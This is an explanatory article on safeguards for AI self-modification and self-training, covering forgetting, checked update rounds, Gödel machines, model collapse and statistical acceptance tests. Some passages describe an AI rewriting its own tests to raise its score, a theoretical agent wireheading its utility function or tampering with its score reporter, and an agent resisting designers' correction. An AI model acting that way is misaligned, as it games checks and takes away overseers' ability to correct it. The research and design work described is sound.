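# Constraints on self-modification and self-training in learning systems

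## What self-training is and what a checked round consists of

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on data, labels or rewards that the model itself produced. It is one form of self-modification, which covers any lasting change that a system makes to its own weights, code or training procedure. A language model can write thousands of worked solutions in the time a person needs for one, and a system that kept learning after its release would not have to wait for its makers to train a successor. But a change that improves one ability can damage another, and the next change then starts from the damaged model. Some researchers therefore let their systems change only in rounds. Each round produces a change, applies it to a copy of the model, and ends with a decision to adopt or discard the result. The evidence is mixed on whether unchecked changes do enough harm to justify this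 routine.

### Weights, gradient updates and forgetting

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems and translates 80% of a set of sentences acceptably. Its developers train it only on its own mathematics answers. Afterwards, it solves 63% of the problems but translates 72% of the sentences acceptably.

A neural network consists of units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news-site explainer of January 2026, treats a snapshot of the current weights as a record of everything the model knows. For a given training example, calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to make the right answer more probable. The full list of these directions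 is the gradient, and a gradient update moves the weights a short distance along it. Because the model uses the same weights for algebra and French, an update computed from an algebra problem alone also changes its French.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, put the side effect into a formula. Let $u$ be the example in training and $o$ some other answer that the model can already give. After one small step, the log-probability of $o$ changes by approximately

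$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta \, \langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u) \rangle$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The angle brackets measure how far the two gradients agree. If they point the same way, learning $u$ strengthens $o$ too; if they point in opposite ways, learning $u$ weakens it. Nothing in the mathematics training holds the product at zero for translation. One could in principle work it out beforehand, but the exact calculation is impractical to repeat on a large model, and the formula describes a single small step where real training takes many.

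The same work separates two routes to damage. In "collision", a few updates conflict strongly with something the model was confident about. In "erosion", many weak conflicts add up. For example, a multiple-choice exam question calls for a letter from A to D, while worked solutions to school mathematics problems open with phrases such as "To solve this". Each training step on the solutions slightly lowers the probability of the letters. Skipping the most extreme updates reduced collision but hardly affected erosion. Giving the mathematics training a different answer format from the one used in deployment worked better. The researchers also warn that ordinary accuracy on the exam can hide erosion, so checking that score alone may miss the damage.

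Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when training changes a network's weights to teach it something new. Researchers have known of it since 1989, and its size varies widely. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, a 2025 study, reports that within 1,000 steps of mathematics training, a 250-million-parameter model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81.0% to 16.5%. Training on equal parts mathematics and the old task prevented the loss entirely.

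The closest measured counterpart to the translation example is far milder. In *Fora*, Zhou and Xie (2026) took a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had specialised in English–Chinese translation and trained it on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Its translation score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.413 to 0.406, a change smaller than the spread between their five runs. Training a mathematics model on translation lowered its mathematics score by 2.3 points, well outside the spread. In *TAPO* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct mathematics slightly improved translation, but the model translated each problem before solving it, so better translation helped to earn the reward.

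A lower score does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reviews cases in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored a lost ability. This matters when choosing a repair, but less to someone who needs a translation today.

### Three ways for a system to change itself

Training on a model's own outputs is common in research. One system, SEAL, learns to write the data for its own further training, and *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that SEAL's performance on earlier tasks declines as the changes accumulate. At least one commercial product uses a similar process. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model Composer on sessions with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, puts the interval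 between versions at as little as five hours. Composer produces the text in those sessions, but the rewards come from how users respond, so the process only partly meets the definition of self-training. Cursor runs regression tests before it releases each version.

In direct weight editing, a research practice, a model uses a program to write new values into its own weights without using gradients. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describe experiments in which 27-billion-parameter models did this.

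A system can also leave the weights alone and rewrite the code around them. This code, called the scaffold or harness, holds the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a program that reads and replaces its own running code, including the code that does the replacing, while the underlying language model stays fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that scaffold changes are typically faster than weight changes and easier to reverse. It also describes self-improving agents in general as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. However, *SIA* (2026) notes that scaffold edits mostly tidy up parsing and retries and rarely add reasoning that the fixed model could not already produce.

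Most deployed language models do not update their own weights. Praising a chatbot's answer does not change the chatbot, as Transformer points out. Gabe Goodhart of IBM gives one reason in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: customers expect what worked yesterday to work today, so "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust." But *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, criticises the laboratories for throwing away their most valuable data.

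AI-assisted development differs from self-training, although "recursive self-improvement" often refers to both. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times from September 2026, gives Anthropic's figure that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. People run the training, a model does much of the work, and the product is usually a successor. Helping with this work does not change the model's own weights. AI-assisted development can overlap with self-training if the people in charge let the assistant generate the training data and stop looking at the result.

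### An unchecked loop

An unchecked update is a change that goes into use without an acceptance test or a damage check. In self-training, such updates form a loop. The model from the example first generates several answers to each of many mathematics problems. A selection step then picks the answers for training, perhaps the most frequent answer to each problem or the one the model rates highest. The training program updates the model's weights using the selected answers, and the changed model generates the next batch.

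Selecting which outputs to train on can make self-training look safer than it is. If a model makes the same algebra mistake in most of its attempts, selecting the most frequent answer picks the wrong one, and training on it makes the mistake more frequent. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes the limiting case for models that write code, in which there is no filter and each model learns only to imitate the last one, with nothing pulling it towards code that runs. A useful outside filter gives more weight to good samples and can slow the decline, but a filter that accepts everything the model is likely to write has the same effect as no filter. The most severe outcome is collapse, in which a model trained on its own outputs loses variety or produces useless text.

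The translation loss can occur without anything so dramatic. After one pass, the developers see that the mathematics score has risen from 60% to 63%, but they have no translation score. The second pass starts from the model that translates 72% of sentences acceptably, and its updates may lower that figure further.

### A checked round

A checked round puts verification, an acceptance test, a damage check and the possibility of going back around the same training step. In order:

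1. Verify the data. Verification compares the training data or reward with something other than the model's own opinion, such as a known answer, a program or a proof checker. A program recomputes the mathematics answers and throws out the wrong ones. This does nothing for translation. Every remaining solution can be correct, and training on it can still disturb weights that translation needs.
2. Train a copy. The model now in use, the incumbent, stays as it is. The changed copy is the candidate. Users are still getting the old translations.
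3. Run the acceptance test. Its threshold is fixed in advance: say, a gain of at least two points on mathematics problems that neither model has trained on. The candidate passes with three. A test of mathematics alone waves the translation loss through.
4. Run the damage check. This looks for lost abilities, or lost safety behaviour, that nobody meant to change. With translation on the list, the check finds the fall from 80% to 72%. With only programming and general knowledge on the list, it finds nothing.
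5. Adopt or discard. If the damage check covered translation, the developers discard the candidate and lose the three points, at least until they find a way of training that keeps both.
6. Keep the old version. Rollback means restoring an earlier saved version of the model. It detects nothing by itself. If the damage check missed the loss and users complain a fortnight later, rollback is what brings the translations back.

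Two further safeguards make the measurements more reliable. A frozen control is an untrained copy of the model that goes through the same evaluation as the trained one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so scores vary between runs. If repeated runs of the untrained copy score between 79% and 81%, that randomness does not explain a score of 72% from the trained model. A protected evaluator keeps the tests, the test data and the adoption rule where the system being changed cannot alter them. Without it, a system that can rewrite its own code could raise its score by rewriting the test. Neither safeguard would reveal the translation loss without a test of translation.

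Working versions of such rounds are stricter than this outline in some places and looser in others. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trains a small model on problems that the model proposes and a program interpreter answers. It releases a candidate only after it passes four checks, and it counts any unmeasured check as failed. This is a sensible default, though a missing translation score blocks a release only if translation is among the checks. A failed retention check puts the forgotten material in a queue, and the rollback command restores the version from which the current one was trained. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires a strict, verified gain and does not allow adoption based on stale tests alone. In a trial on a small model, its gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

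A single score can combine gain and damage. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) does this for changes to a scaffold, with the rule

$$\tilde{s} = s - 2\rho$$

where $s$ is the candidate's score and $\rho$ the fraction of the incumbent's solved tasks that the candidate no longer solves. Apply it to the mathematics example, and suppose that the three-point gain consists of five newly solved problems in every hundred and two newly failed ones. Two of the incumbent's sixty is about 3.3%, so the candidate scores 63 − 6.7, or about 56, against the incumbent's 60. The rule counts a net improvement as a step back. Translation still appears nowhere in it, because $\rho$ ranges only over tasks in the test set. Nor does a lower score lead straight to rollback: the loop tolerates small dips, and goes back only after two rounds without improvement or a drop of 25 points, so that one unlucky measurement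 does not throw away useful work.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) tries to stop damage before it happens. Its gate picks the action with the largest expected gain, on condition that for every ability $j$ on a protected list

$$\Pr[\delta_j < -\epsilon] \le \alpha$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the change in that ability, $\epsilon$ the largest loss the developers will accept, and $\alpha$ the risk they accept of exceeding it. The gate's reliability then depends on the protected list and the quality of the forecast. Passing any such gate is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Learning to Compose* (2026), whose method keeps the old robot-control code whenever new code fails its checks, states that the results used for acceptance are not an independent audit, because an audit needs test cases that were not used to propose or choose the change.

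### The claims to test

The case for checked rounds consists of five claims. Each can fail while the others stand.

1. Unchecked updates do damage. The 250-million-parameter model is a dramatic instance, but it learned from a supplied dataset and not from its own answers. That difference could matter a great deal. Ren, Deng and colleagues trace much forgetting to training text that the model finds very improbable, and a model's own fresh output seldom contains any. *TAPO* likewise reports severe forgetting after plain imitation training and none to speak of when the model learned from its own current attempts. Evidence for this claim has to come from self-training itself, with a frozen control beside it.

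2. The damage is hard to predict. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts forgetting question by question, as answers that were right before training and wrong after. Across most of the reasoning models in one comparison it found little, yet one mathematics model had forgotten substantially in many categories. If developers could tell from the data and the starting model which abilities would suffer, they could protect those few, by mixing in old examples for instance, and skip the broad search.

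3. Checks detect the damage. This depends on what they cover. *CapTrack* (2026) finds that most earlier studies of forgetting in language models evaluated only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use. A check can also include the right ability and measure it badly, as with exam accuracy that hides erosion.

4. Rollback limits the damage. It restores the saved weights exactly. It does not recall the bad translations that people received in the meantime, and if five further rounds have built on the faulty version, going back gives up their gains as well. The claim is therefore partly about speed: how soon somebody notices.

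5. The cost is worth paying. Tests take computing time and delay releases, and a strict rule rejects some changes that would have been improvements. A fair trial gives checked and unchecked training the same total budget, tests included, and compares the models at the end on abilities that neither procedure used for selection. A checked loop that loses no translation but learns almost no mathematics would fail it.

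## Formal results on systems that change themselves

The strictest acceptance test would be a mathematical proof that the change helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, and a proof searcher that runs beside it. The searcher works from axioms. These describe the hardware, the machine's initial program, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which puts a number on the machine's expected future success with computing costs included. The searcher goes systematically through pairs, each made up of a replacement program and a candidate proof. It stops when a proof establishes that

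$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{do not switch yet})$$

where $u$ is the present utility function. The replacement then takes over and may overwrite everything, the proof searcher included.

The right-hand side, the value of not switching, already includes every better replacement the machine might find later, because a machine that does not switch goes on searching. Schmidhuber uses this to prove a global optimality theorem in a few lines. The theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, adopting the replacement is worth more than waiting for another. The optimum is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof searcher. The inequality also prevents the machine from cheating by giving itself a new utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing. The machine evaluates every change with its present utility function, so it can change that function only if the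 change is an improvement by the function's own measure.

Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that switching is better without working out the utility of either course. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine has to pass over some real improvements. It also has to skip any whose proof would take more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That remark doesn't fit neural networks well, since people constantly improve them without proving anything, by training them and looking at the results.

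A proof about the model in the running example, whose mathematics training damaged its translation, would need axioms stating which sentences people will submit and what makes a translation acceptable. Nobody has a formula for either. The network's weights also lack the kind of specification that usually lets people reason about the behaviour of ordinary code, so the practical way to learn what the weights do to a given sentence is to run the network.

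The Gödel machine can run a program and use the result in a proof. One of its instructions turns an observation of the machine's memory into a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out its result. A proof could therefore include the statement "The candidate solved 630 of these 1,000 problems." But this implies nothing about the next problem without an axiom that connects the problems already tried with those still to come. If the axiom is that both come at random from the same source, the conclusion holds only with some probability, and the proof has become a statistical test. Later acceptance rules use such tests instead of proofs.

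### Undoing changes afterwards

In 1997, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering published a method that requires no proof. Their success-story algorithm lets a learner change its own program at any time, including the part that makes the changes. The algorithm periodically checks the rewards earned so far and undoes changes that were not followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward.

Suppose a learner earns 2 points an hour for ten hours and then changes itself. It earns 3 an hour for the next ten hours, changes itself again, and earns 2.5 an hour for ten more. The learner undoes the second change because its average since then, 2.5, is lower than its average since the first change, 2.75. It keeps the first change because 2.75 is higher than its lifetime average of 2.5.

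The Gödel machine has an acceptance test but no rollback, whereas the success-story algorithm accepts changes without a test and can roll them back later. The advantage of judging late is that each measurement runs up to the present, so a change gets credit for later improvements that it made possible. However, the learner keeps every bad change until the next evaluation, and its rewards may fall for reasons unrelated to the change. If they fell only because the problems got harder in the last ten hours, the algorithm has discarded a useful change, and it has no frozen control to reveal the mistake. The evaluator is also not fully protected, because the learner's own modifiable program determines when evaluations happen. Schmidhuber reports that such learners solved a complex task with a far larger state space than most in the literature. He also concedes that the method measures usefulness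 empirically and does not necessarily favour changes that are provably best.

### Rational agents that can rewrite themselves

Both designs impose a rule about which changes survive, but a sufficiently rational agent might not need one. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems and found cases in which it fails.

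At each time step in their model, the agent acts in the world and picks the policy it will follow at the next step, which may be its current one. A policy is a rule that turns the history so far into an action. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later utility count for less. The agent can adopt practically any policy at any time and knows that its actions can change its policy. Self-modification as such neither raises nor lowers its utility, and its predictions about the world do not depend on whether it modifies itself.

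What happens next turns on how the agent values the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to install a function that returns 1 for everything. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and does exactly this.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present function but predicts it as though its present policy would carry on acting. Self-modification then makes no difference to its calculations, and it may adopt a ruinous policy by accident.
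- A "realistic" agent scores with its present function and predicts with the policy that it will really have.

For the realistic agent, self-modification is harmless. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then at every history $h_t$ that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q_1(h_t, \pi_t(h_t)) = Q_1(h_t, \pi_1(h_t))$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy in force at step $t$ and $Q_1$ is the expected discounted utility of an action by the original utility function. The policy may have changed many times, and its choices are still as good as those of the first one.

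The proof proceeds one time step at a time. Suppose the current policy acts optimally and could hand over to a successor that would choose a worse action after some observation. Because the model gives every observation a positive probability, this successor lowers expected utility, perhaps only slightly. Keeping the initial policy would avoid the loss, so an exact maximiser never hands over to the worse successor. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

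Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, attack the word "exact". They keep the model and replace the perfect maximiser with an $\epsilon$-optimiser, an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to $\epsilon$. Such an agent can accept a slightly worse successor. Discounting makes matters worse, because a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ weighs only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The agent meets its standard as long as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \epsilon$, so by step $t$ the expected loss can be as large as

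$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is simply all the utility there is to lose. Until the loss reaches it, the bound grows exponentially.

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent can expect a total discounted reward of at most 100 from any step on. Suppose the agent's error $\epsilon$ is 1, or one per cent of that maximum. To show that their bound is nearly tight, Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each of which hands over to the next. With these numbers, the first 459 policies act perfectly and every later one takes the worst action available. The whole plan loses less than 1 when valued from the start, but all 100 when valued from step 460. Making the agent a hundred times more accurate, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, only delays the failure to about step 920.

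Other imperfections are much less dangerous in this model. If the agent maximises exactly but its utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, its loss at any time is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 out of 100 for an error of 0.01. Mistaken beliefs about the world and too steep a discount also cause losses that do not grow with time. In all these cases the agent exactly maximises a slightly wrong objective, and by the argument of Everitt and colleagues, that objective will not drift further.

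The contrast is partly due to the definitions. The theorem on growing losses requires near-optimality only at the start, so a fixed program that worked perfectly for 459 steps and then stopped would also meet the requirement. Self-modification does add a way for an agent to lose good judgement it once had. A decision procedure that stays within $\epsilon$ of the best at every step never faces a larger loss, provided that nothing replaces it. Tětek and colleagues also stress that their result describes a worst case and that not every such agent would do this badly.

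Two of the assumptions bear directly on checked rounds. Tětek and colleagues assume that no human can correct the agent, so their result is a reason to have someone outside who can, though it doesn't measure how much that person would help. Everitt and colleagues assume that the original utility function is right. If it is wrong, the realistic agent, which handles its own changes best, will resist the designers' attempts to repair it. Their theorem also doesn't rule out an agent that leaves its goals alone but tampers with the chess program that reports its score, a problem that only something like a protected evaluator addresses.

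Neither theorem describes a language model in ordinary self-training, because gradient updates change the model without it comparing possible successors and choosing one. These updates do not account for abilities outside the current batch. If the self-training loop resembles any of these agents, it is the ignorant one, which is indifferent to how a change affects its later behaviour. Models that write their own weight edits are closer to the theory because they choose the change, but there is no obvious way to measure their $\epsilon$.

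### When a better score is not enough

The agents in these theorems can calculate expected values, but a developer has only a finite set of test results. A system that is allowed to keep changing itself has many chances to find a change that scores well on those tests by luck. For example, if a million candidates guess at random on a validation set (examples held back from training) of 20 yes-or-no questions, about one will get all 20 right, but its chance of answering the next question correctly will still be one half.

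*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this danger for systems that can enlarge themselves. It measures the capacity of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples to which the family can fit every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. In its example, a learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$, and the learner may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its utility on the evidence it has. Each step looks justified, but without a limit the learner eventually has polynomials that can fit any labels, and a good fit is then no evidence about new points.

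The theorem concerns everything that the system could turn into. Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ be the union of all the families of models that the system's own rule for accepting changes can lead it to. A family is learnable, in the sense meant here, if for any accuracy and confidence short of perfection there is some number of examples that suffices, whatever source the examples come from. Wang and colleagues prove that the reachable models are learnable if and only if there is a finite $K$ such that

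$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K$$

The proof assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source and that training and validation examples are separate. Both directions follow from classical results about fixed families of models. The new step is applying those results to the union, which can be far larger than any of its parts. A single trained classifier, treated as a family of one, has a VC dimension of zero, but a collection of such classifiers can have an infinite VC dimension, so checking the size of each candidate separately is not a safeguard.

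From this the paper draws a "Two-Gate" rule. Before anyone looks at the validation data, the developers fix a family $\mathcal{G}_{K(m)}$ whose VC dimension is at most $K(m)$, a cap set according to the number $m$ of training examples. A change passes only if the new models all lie within that family and the candidate's validation error $\hat{R}_V$ satisfies

$$\hat{R}_V(\text{candidate}) \le \hat{R}_V(\text{incumbent}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

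Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any member of the family. It appears twice because validation may underestimate the candidate's error and overestimate the incumbent's at the same time. The remaining margin is $\tau$, so with high probability every accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. This also limits the number of accepted changes. If the error starts at 40%, cannot go below 10% and must fall by at least two points each time, at most fifteen changes can be accepted.

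Wang and colleagues' bound cannot serve as a practical threshold for a large network, even if a margin and a fixed limit on growth are sensible. They give $\varepsilon_V$ only up to a constant, as roughly $\sqrt{(K + \log(1/\delta_V))/n_V}$ for $n_V$ validation examples and a failure probability of $\delta_V$. With the constant set to one, a 5% chance of failure and a modest family with $K = 100$, ten thousand validation examples give an $\varepsilon_V$ of about 0.10, so a candidate must improve by more than twenty points to be accepted. Accepting the three-point gain in the mathematics example would require some 460,000 validation problems. A neural network's capacity typically grows with the number of weights, and with $K$ at a billion the figure exceeds four trillion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts.

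A more basic limitation is that a network of fixed size already meets the theorem's condition, because every setting of the weights that self-training can reach belongs to one family of finite capacity. The network can still forget its French without leaving that family. The theorem also assumes examples from a fixed outside source, which a system that writes its own training data does not have. The theorem is aimed at agents that add memory, tools or new components over time. Even for those agents, the paper's proof that capacity grows without bound requires a utility function that rewards capacity itself.

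The guarantee also depends on a protected evaluator. Without one, every change to the gate must pass an equally strict check, and that check needs protection too. Wang and colleagues describe this regress but do not claim to solve it.

### Model collapse in the simplest case

The learnability theorem does not cover how self-training changes the data. The smallest example uses a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, instead of a network. The curve has two parameters, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures spread. Each round consists of drawing $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the current curve, fitting a new curve to them, and discarding the old one. The next round uses the new curve.

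The standard way to fit, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the numbers are most probable. Its mean is the sample average $\bar{x}$, and its variance is the average squared distance from $\bar{x}$. Some algebra relates this to distances from the true mean:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2 - (\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

The first term on the right has an expected value of $\sigma^2$. The second is the squared error of the sample average, with an expected value of $\sigma^2/n$. So the fitted variance has the expected value

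$$\sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

The shortfall arises because the sample average is closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean is. The next generation starts from the narrower curve and loses the same fraction again, so after $t$ generations the expected variance is $\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^t\sigma^2$. For $n = 100$ and $t = 100$, this is $0.99^{100}\sigma^2$, or about 37% of the original variance.

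Statisticians know this bias and usually correct it by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This keeps the variance at its original level when averaged over many runs, but the variance in an individual run still tends to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and a long product of such factors tends to zero in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up. Results without the correction are also skewed. After 100 generations the average variance is 37% of the original, but half of all runs end below about 13%, and roughly two in three end between 3% and 55%. The theory is complete for this case, yet it predicts the damage to any single run only loosely. The centre also shifts, by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) in a typical run of this length.

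How fast this happens depends on the sample size, $n$. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that the standard deviation of a refitted Gaussian falls to zero in roughly $n$ generations. For a model that only learns how often each word occurs, the time until a word disappears is approximately proportional to its count in the original text. A word that appeared once has more than a one-in-three chance of being absent from the next sample of the same size, and once its estimated probability is zero it cannot come back. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time when samples are large. With a million numbers per generation, the Gaussian's expected variance falls by about 0.01% in a hundred generations.

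Sampling error alone would thus be a minor problem for a model that trains on millions of documents. But networks also fit their training data imperfectly, and the Gaussian calculation leaves out the errors this causes. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues repeatedly trained generative models on model-generated data. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), the tails of the original distribution disappeared and the models drifted towards degenerate approximations of it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) attributes the loss of the tails to much the same mechanism as in the word-counting model. Generated content tends to leave out the rare content of the real training data, so the next model never encounters it.

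These experiments show that collapse can happen in real networks as well as in bell curves, but not that every use of a model's own output causes it. An earlier study by Alemohammad and colleagues (2023), which *Anchored or Drifting* also describes, linked the decline in quality or variety to a shortage of fresh real data in each generation.

### Keeping the original data

Developers can keep the original data when they train on synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models tended towards collapse when each generation's synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real data. This held across a range of model sizes, architectures and training settings, and results were similar for models that generate molecular structures or images.

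The bell curve shows why accumulation has such a large effect. Let generation $k$ fit its curve to everything so far, which is $kn$ numbers, the first $n$ of them real. The newest $n$ numbers make up a fraction $1/k$ of the pool. Their spread falls short by one part in $n$, which costs the pool a fraction $1/(nk)$ of its variance. But their average also differs a little from that of the older numbers, and this difference gives back $(k-1)/(nk^2)$. The net loss in generation $k$ is

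$$\frac{1}{nk} - \frac{k-1}{nk^2} = \frac{1}{nk^2}$$

where replacement would have cost $1/n$ every time. Losses that shrink with the square of $k$ add up to a finite total. For $n = 100$, the expected variance stays above 98% of the original for ever. By the hundredth generation only one number in a hundred is real, yet the curve has hardly narrowed, because the early synthetic numbers came from curves that were still close to the truth.

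*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* cites several later studies that found that error stays bounded when synthetic data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews a set of error bounds with a stricter condition, which requires both a non-negligible share of real data and a training procedure that remains stable under repetition.

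Keeping the data is an easy precaution that requires no acceptance test, damage check or rollback, so it weakens any argument for checked rounds that rests on collapse alone. It is less clear how much this applies to the self-training loop in the mathematics example. That loop trains only on the latest selected answers, as in the replacement experiments, but each round starts from the incumbent's weights, which retain much of what the model learned from the original data. The loop also filters its data, and none of these calculations include filtering. Accumulation preserves the variety of the original data but doesn't correct errors, so a recurring algebra mistake builds up in the pool.

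## Statistical tests for accepting an update

If a candidate solves 63% of a sample of mathematics problems and the incumbent solves 60%, the candidate may be better, or the sample may have favored it by chance. A statistical test limits how often developers adopt a candidate because of such chance results. They choose an error rate, usually 5%, and set the threshold so that a candidate no better than the incumbent passes at most that often.

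A 5% chance of accepting a useless update is tolerable for one test, but a self-training system may need a test in every round. Suppose forty candidates in a row are no better than the current model and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87%, and it exceeds one half by the fourteenth candidate. Some real candidates are improvements, so 87% is pessimistic. But each false acceptance has lasting effects, because the next candidates start from the accepted model.

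*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as safe if the probability that it returns a policy below a chosen standard is at most $\delta$. Testing two policies on the same data and returning whichever passes can double the error rate. The paper's algorithm therefore uses one fifth of the data to choose a candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

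This handles one round. Thomas and colleagues also ran the procedure repeatedly, and their paper bounded the chance of accepting a bad policy in $k$ rounds by $2\delta$. After a reader spotted the mistake, *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, this bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds and guarantees nothing. The true risk may well be lower, but the original paper's protection against repeated testing applied only within a round.

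### An error budget for the whole run

One remedy is to fix the error rate for the entire run and divide it among the attempts. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) builds an acceptance rule on this idea. The Gödel machine it is named after requires a proof that a change helps, and the paper uses a statistical test instead.

The system may generate candidates by any method and screen them on development data. It then picks one and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the kind of test. Before seeing any results, it reserves a share $\alpha_k$ of the error budget for attempt $k$. Both models then answer the same fresh problems. The result for each problem is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, so it is 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The candidate replaces the incumbent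 only if it passes the test at level $\alpha_k$. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its share.

For a total budget of $\delta = 0.05$, one possible division is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

The first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, which never exceeds 0.05 however long the run continues. If the developers know in advance that there will be forty attempts, they can give each 0.00125. The declining schedule gives the first five attempts more than this and later attempts less.

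Let $H_k$ be the event that the candidate at attempt $k$ is truly no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that it passes. The test is valid if, whenever $H_k$ holds, the probability of $A_k$ given everything that happened before the attempt is at most $\alpha_k$. Then

$$\Pr\left(\bigcup_{k}(H_k\cap A_k)\right) \le \sum_k \Pr(H_k\cap A_k) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of at least one false acceptance in the whole run. The first inequality is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. The second holds because each test is valid, and the third follows from the budget. The union bound does not require independent events, which matters here because each candidate depends on the results of earlier attempts.

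With a probability of at least 95%, every accepted change raises the expected score, so that score never falls. Wu and colleagues combine known statistical methods and specify what must happen around the test, such as checking that the deployed model is the one that passed.

### How many problems a test needs

The simplest of their tests fixes the number of problems $n$ beforehand and accepts the candidate if

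$$\bar{X} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}} > 0$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average difference in score. The square root is a safety margin that holds for any differences between −1 and 1. If the true gain is $\mu$, the observed average falls short of it by more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)/n}$ with a probability of at most $\beta$. The candidate therefore passes with a probability of at least $1-\beta$ if $\mu$ is larger than both margins together, which means

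$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

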